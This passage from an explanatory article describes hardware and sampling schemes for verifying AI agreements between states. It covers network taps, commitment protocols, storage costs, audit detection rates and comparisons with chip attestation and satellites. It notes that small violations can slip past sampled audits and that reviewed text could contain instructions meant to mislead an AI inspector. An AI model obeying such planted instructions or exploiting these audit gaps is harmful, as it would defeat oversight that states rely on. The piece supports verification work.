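where ⊕ gives 1 for each position at which the two binary numbers differ and 0 for each position at which they agree.

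For example, if a = 1011 and b = 0110, then r = 1101. If the verifier picks b at random and the operator has to commit to a without knowing b, all 16 values of r are equally likely, whatever a is. The same holds the other way round, so each side needs to trust only its own source of random numbers.

Numbers this short would need extra random data in their commitments. The device that reveals its number last can work out r before revealing it and refuse to continue if r doesn't suit its owner, so the two sides should treat a refusal as a fault. The devices prepare the numbers in bulk so that messages don't have to wait for them. Both sides can use splitters to confirm that the gateway uses the numbers in the right order.

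Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and assume that the service sends every token in a separate message of about 200 bytes. In a year, the operator would have to store 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) of answers. At €500 for a 28-terabyte disk, the disks would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. With one hash per token, the verifier would have to store another 200 petabytes. Hashing 100 messages at a time would reduce this to 2 petabytes.

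These estimates are deliberately high for text, which the operator could also compress. But the price covers only the disks, not spare copies or the machines to run them, and the calculation includes only answers to customers. Cankaya says that much of the traffic, even at a GPU server, is unrelated to running or training models, and lists the actual composition of the traffic as an open question. If total traffic were 100 times the volume of the answers, the disks would cost €2.25 billion.

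Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and they expect the parts to cost less than the labour. Specialists would still have to attack the design to find its weaknesses.

The proposal doesn't cover how to re-execute the recorded work, decide whether that work was allowed, or guard the building. It also doesn't help the verifier find data centres that the operator hasn't declared.

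### What 300 or 3,000 checks can find

The verifier can re-execute only a small sample of the recorded workloads. The table applies the sampling formula used earlier for stored weights and assumes that every check of a forbidden workload detects it.

| Share of workloads that break the agreement | Detection with 300 checks | Detection with 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.1% | Almost 100% |
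| 0.1% | 25.9% | 95.0% |
| 0.01% | 3.0% | 25.9% |

The size of the data centre doesn't affect these percentages, so the verifier can audit a huge operator with a few thousand checks. But at that scale, even a small percentage can be a large number of requests. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles about 17 billion requests a day. If 3,000 checks find no violations, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of requests broke the agreement, which could be 17 million a day. If the verifier makes only 300 checks and finds no violations, the limit is about 170 million.

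Suppose the operator used a permitted model for 1,000 forbidden requests in one day. An audit of 3,000 requests would have about a 0.02% chance of including any of them, and the verifier would need to check roughly 51 million for a 95% chance. A 3,000-request audit could reveal a secret programme that uses a noticeable part of the data centre. It would probably miss a small influence campaign, even though forbidden uses of permitted models are the reason for recording individual requests.

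The checks may also miss violations in the sample. If the screening software detects only half the forbidden workloads it examines, the chance that 3,000 checks find at least one violation, at a violation rate of 0.1%, falls from 95% to 78%.

Cankaya hopes that zero-knowledge proofs will eventually replace the isolated room, and sampling makes them more practical. At zkLLM's speed of 803 seconds per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, three GPUs could produce 300 proofs a day, and 28 could produce 3,000. Cankaya extrapolates that a proof for a model 100 times larger would take ten times as long, so 3,000 proofs a day would need about 280 GPUs, or 0.14% of the example fleet. That estimate goes far beyond the model sizes tested. zkLLM's proofs also use whole numbers, so the proven answer might differ from the one the tap recorded.

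### Other ways to verify an agreement

In their July 2025 report, Harack and colleagues compare network hardware with three other ways for states to check each other.

| Approach | What it can show | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Large sites, power supplies and gaps in declarations | Now | Gives little reliable detail about computations |
| Mechanisms on the AI chip | Which code ran on which data | Soon for existing features, several years for new ones | Nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip without destroying it |
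| Hardware elsewhere in the data centre | Traffic between machines or with the outside | Perhaps several months of focused work | Cost and difficulty at large scale are unknown |
| Access to staff | What an organisation is doing and why | Comparatively soon | People may be unreliable or reveal secrets |

Harack and colleagues recommend combining approaches because each has weaknesses. Satellites and intelligence would have to find undeclared data centres, because taps can only be installed at known sites. Attestation by AI chips and commitments from network hardware could run side by side, since they depend on different hardware.

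One proposal would send the plaintext to a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard, whereas Cankaya prefers a room in the operator's own facility. With a room on site, secret data never leave the facility, even in encrypted form, but every monitored site needs its own room, and each room is another place where secrets could leak. A neutral centre means fewer places to guard, but the data have to travel, and a single break-in could expose the secrets of many operators.

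Harack and colleagues also describe a way to check a new model before the operator can use it, whereas Cankaya's audits detect violations only after they have happened. Hardware at the edge of the data centre encrypts the finished model with two keys, one from each side. The neutral centre examines the model, and the verifier then hands over its key. However, the verifier could withhold its key in a dispute and deprive the operator of a model that cost a great deal to train. The method would also be too slow for answering customers, who expect a reply within seconds.

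Their scheme can't by itself verify AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet. This is a large gap because many systems now search the web as they work. Cankaya's taps would at least record what a website sent back, so the machines in the isolated room could give the model the same text again.

### What exists so far

Many of the parts are already in use or have working prototypes. The German stock exchange uses 60 network devices to copy and timestamp its traffic for regulators. Researchers have built a switch that rewrites traffic at 100 gigabits a second. The data centre in the storage estimate would send about 320 gigabits of answers a second, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 12 hashing circuits could handle 410 gigabits a second. The circuits would take up 13% of a programmable chip that costs about $4,000.

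No one has built any of the complete systems. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. Cankaya describes the larger design as a working draft and invites readers to find its mistakes. The system is meant to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, preferably less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. No one has tested these targets with a prototype.

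The audit depends on the taps capturing all the traffic, but the operator owns the building, so guards and sensors would have to ensure that nobody adds another cable or moves a tap. Cankaya hasn't settled how to install the taps securely or power them. A tap at the edge also can't detect work whose results stay inside. Timed memory challenges could help, as could comparing the declared work with what the hardware can do.

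Training is harder to monitor than answering requests because it may involve a whole data centre, whose chips exchange enormous amounts of data. The verifier would have to treat the entire cluster as one unit or tap the much faster internal links. Amodo Design, the company behind the memory-wiping experiments, is studying whether simple splitters work at those speeds.

The isolated room creates a different risk for the operator, because the verifier's machines there are programmable and handle the operator's weights and customer data. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter.

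Checking whether a model is on a list is simple, but deciding whether a text belongs to an influence campaign takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors and cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI model used power, temperature and similar readings to judge whether a machine was training a model or running one. Interpreting text is harder, and the text could include instructions designed to mislead the inspector. If the three groups used different AI inspectors, disagreements about borderline cases would sometimes block the verdict, while identical inspectors would make the same mistakes.

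Cankaya and colleagues propose starting with one server that runs a model, one gateway and one server that checks the records. This would be a cheap way to test whether the hashes and the re-executed answers match in practice, but not whether guards and inspectors could protect the equipment from the state that owns the building.
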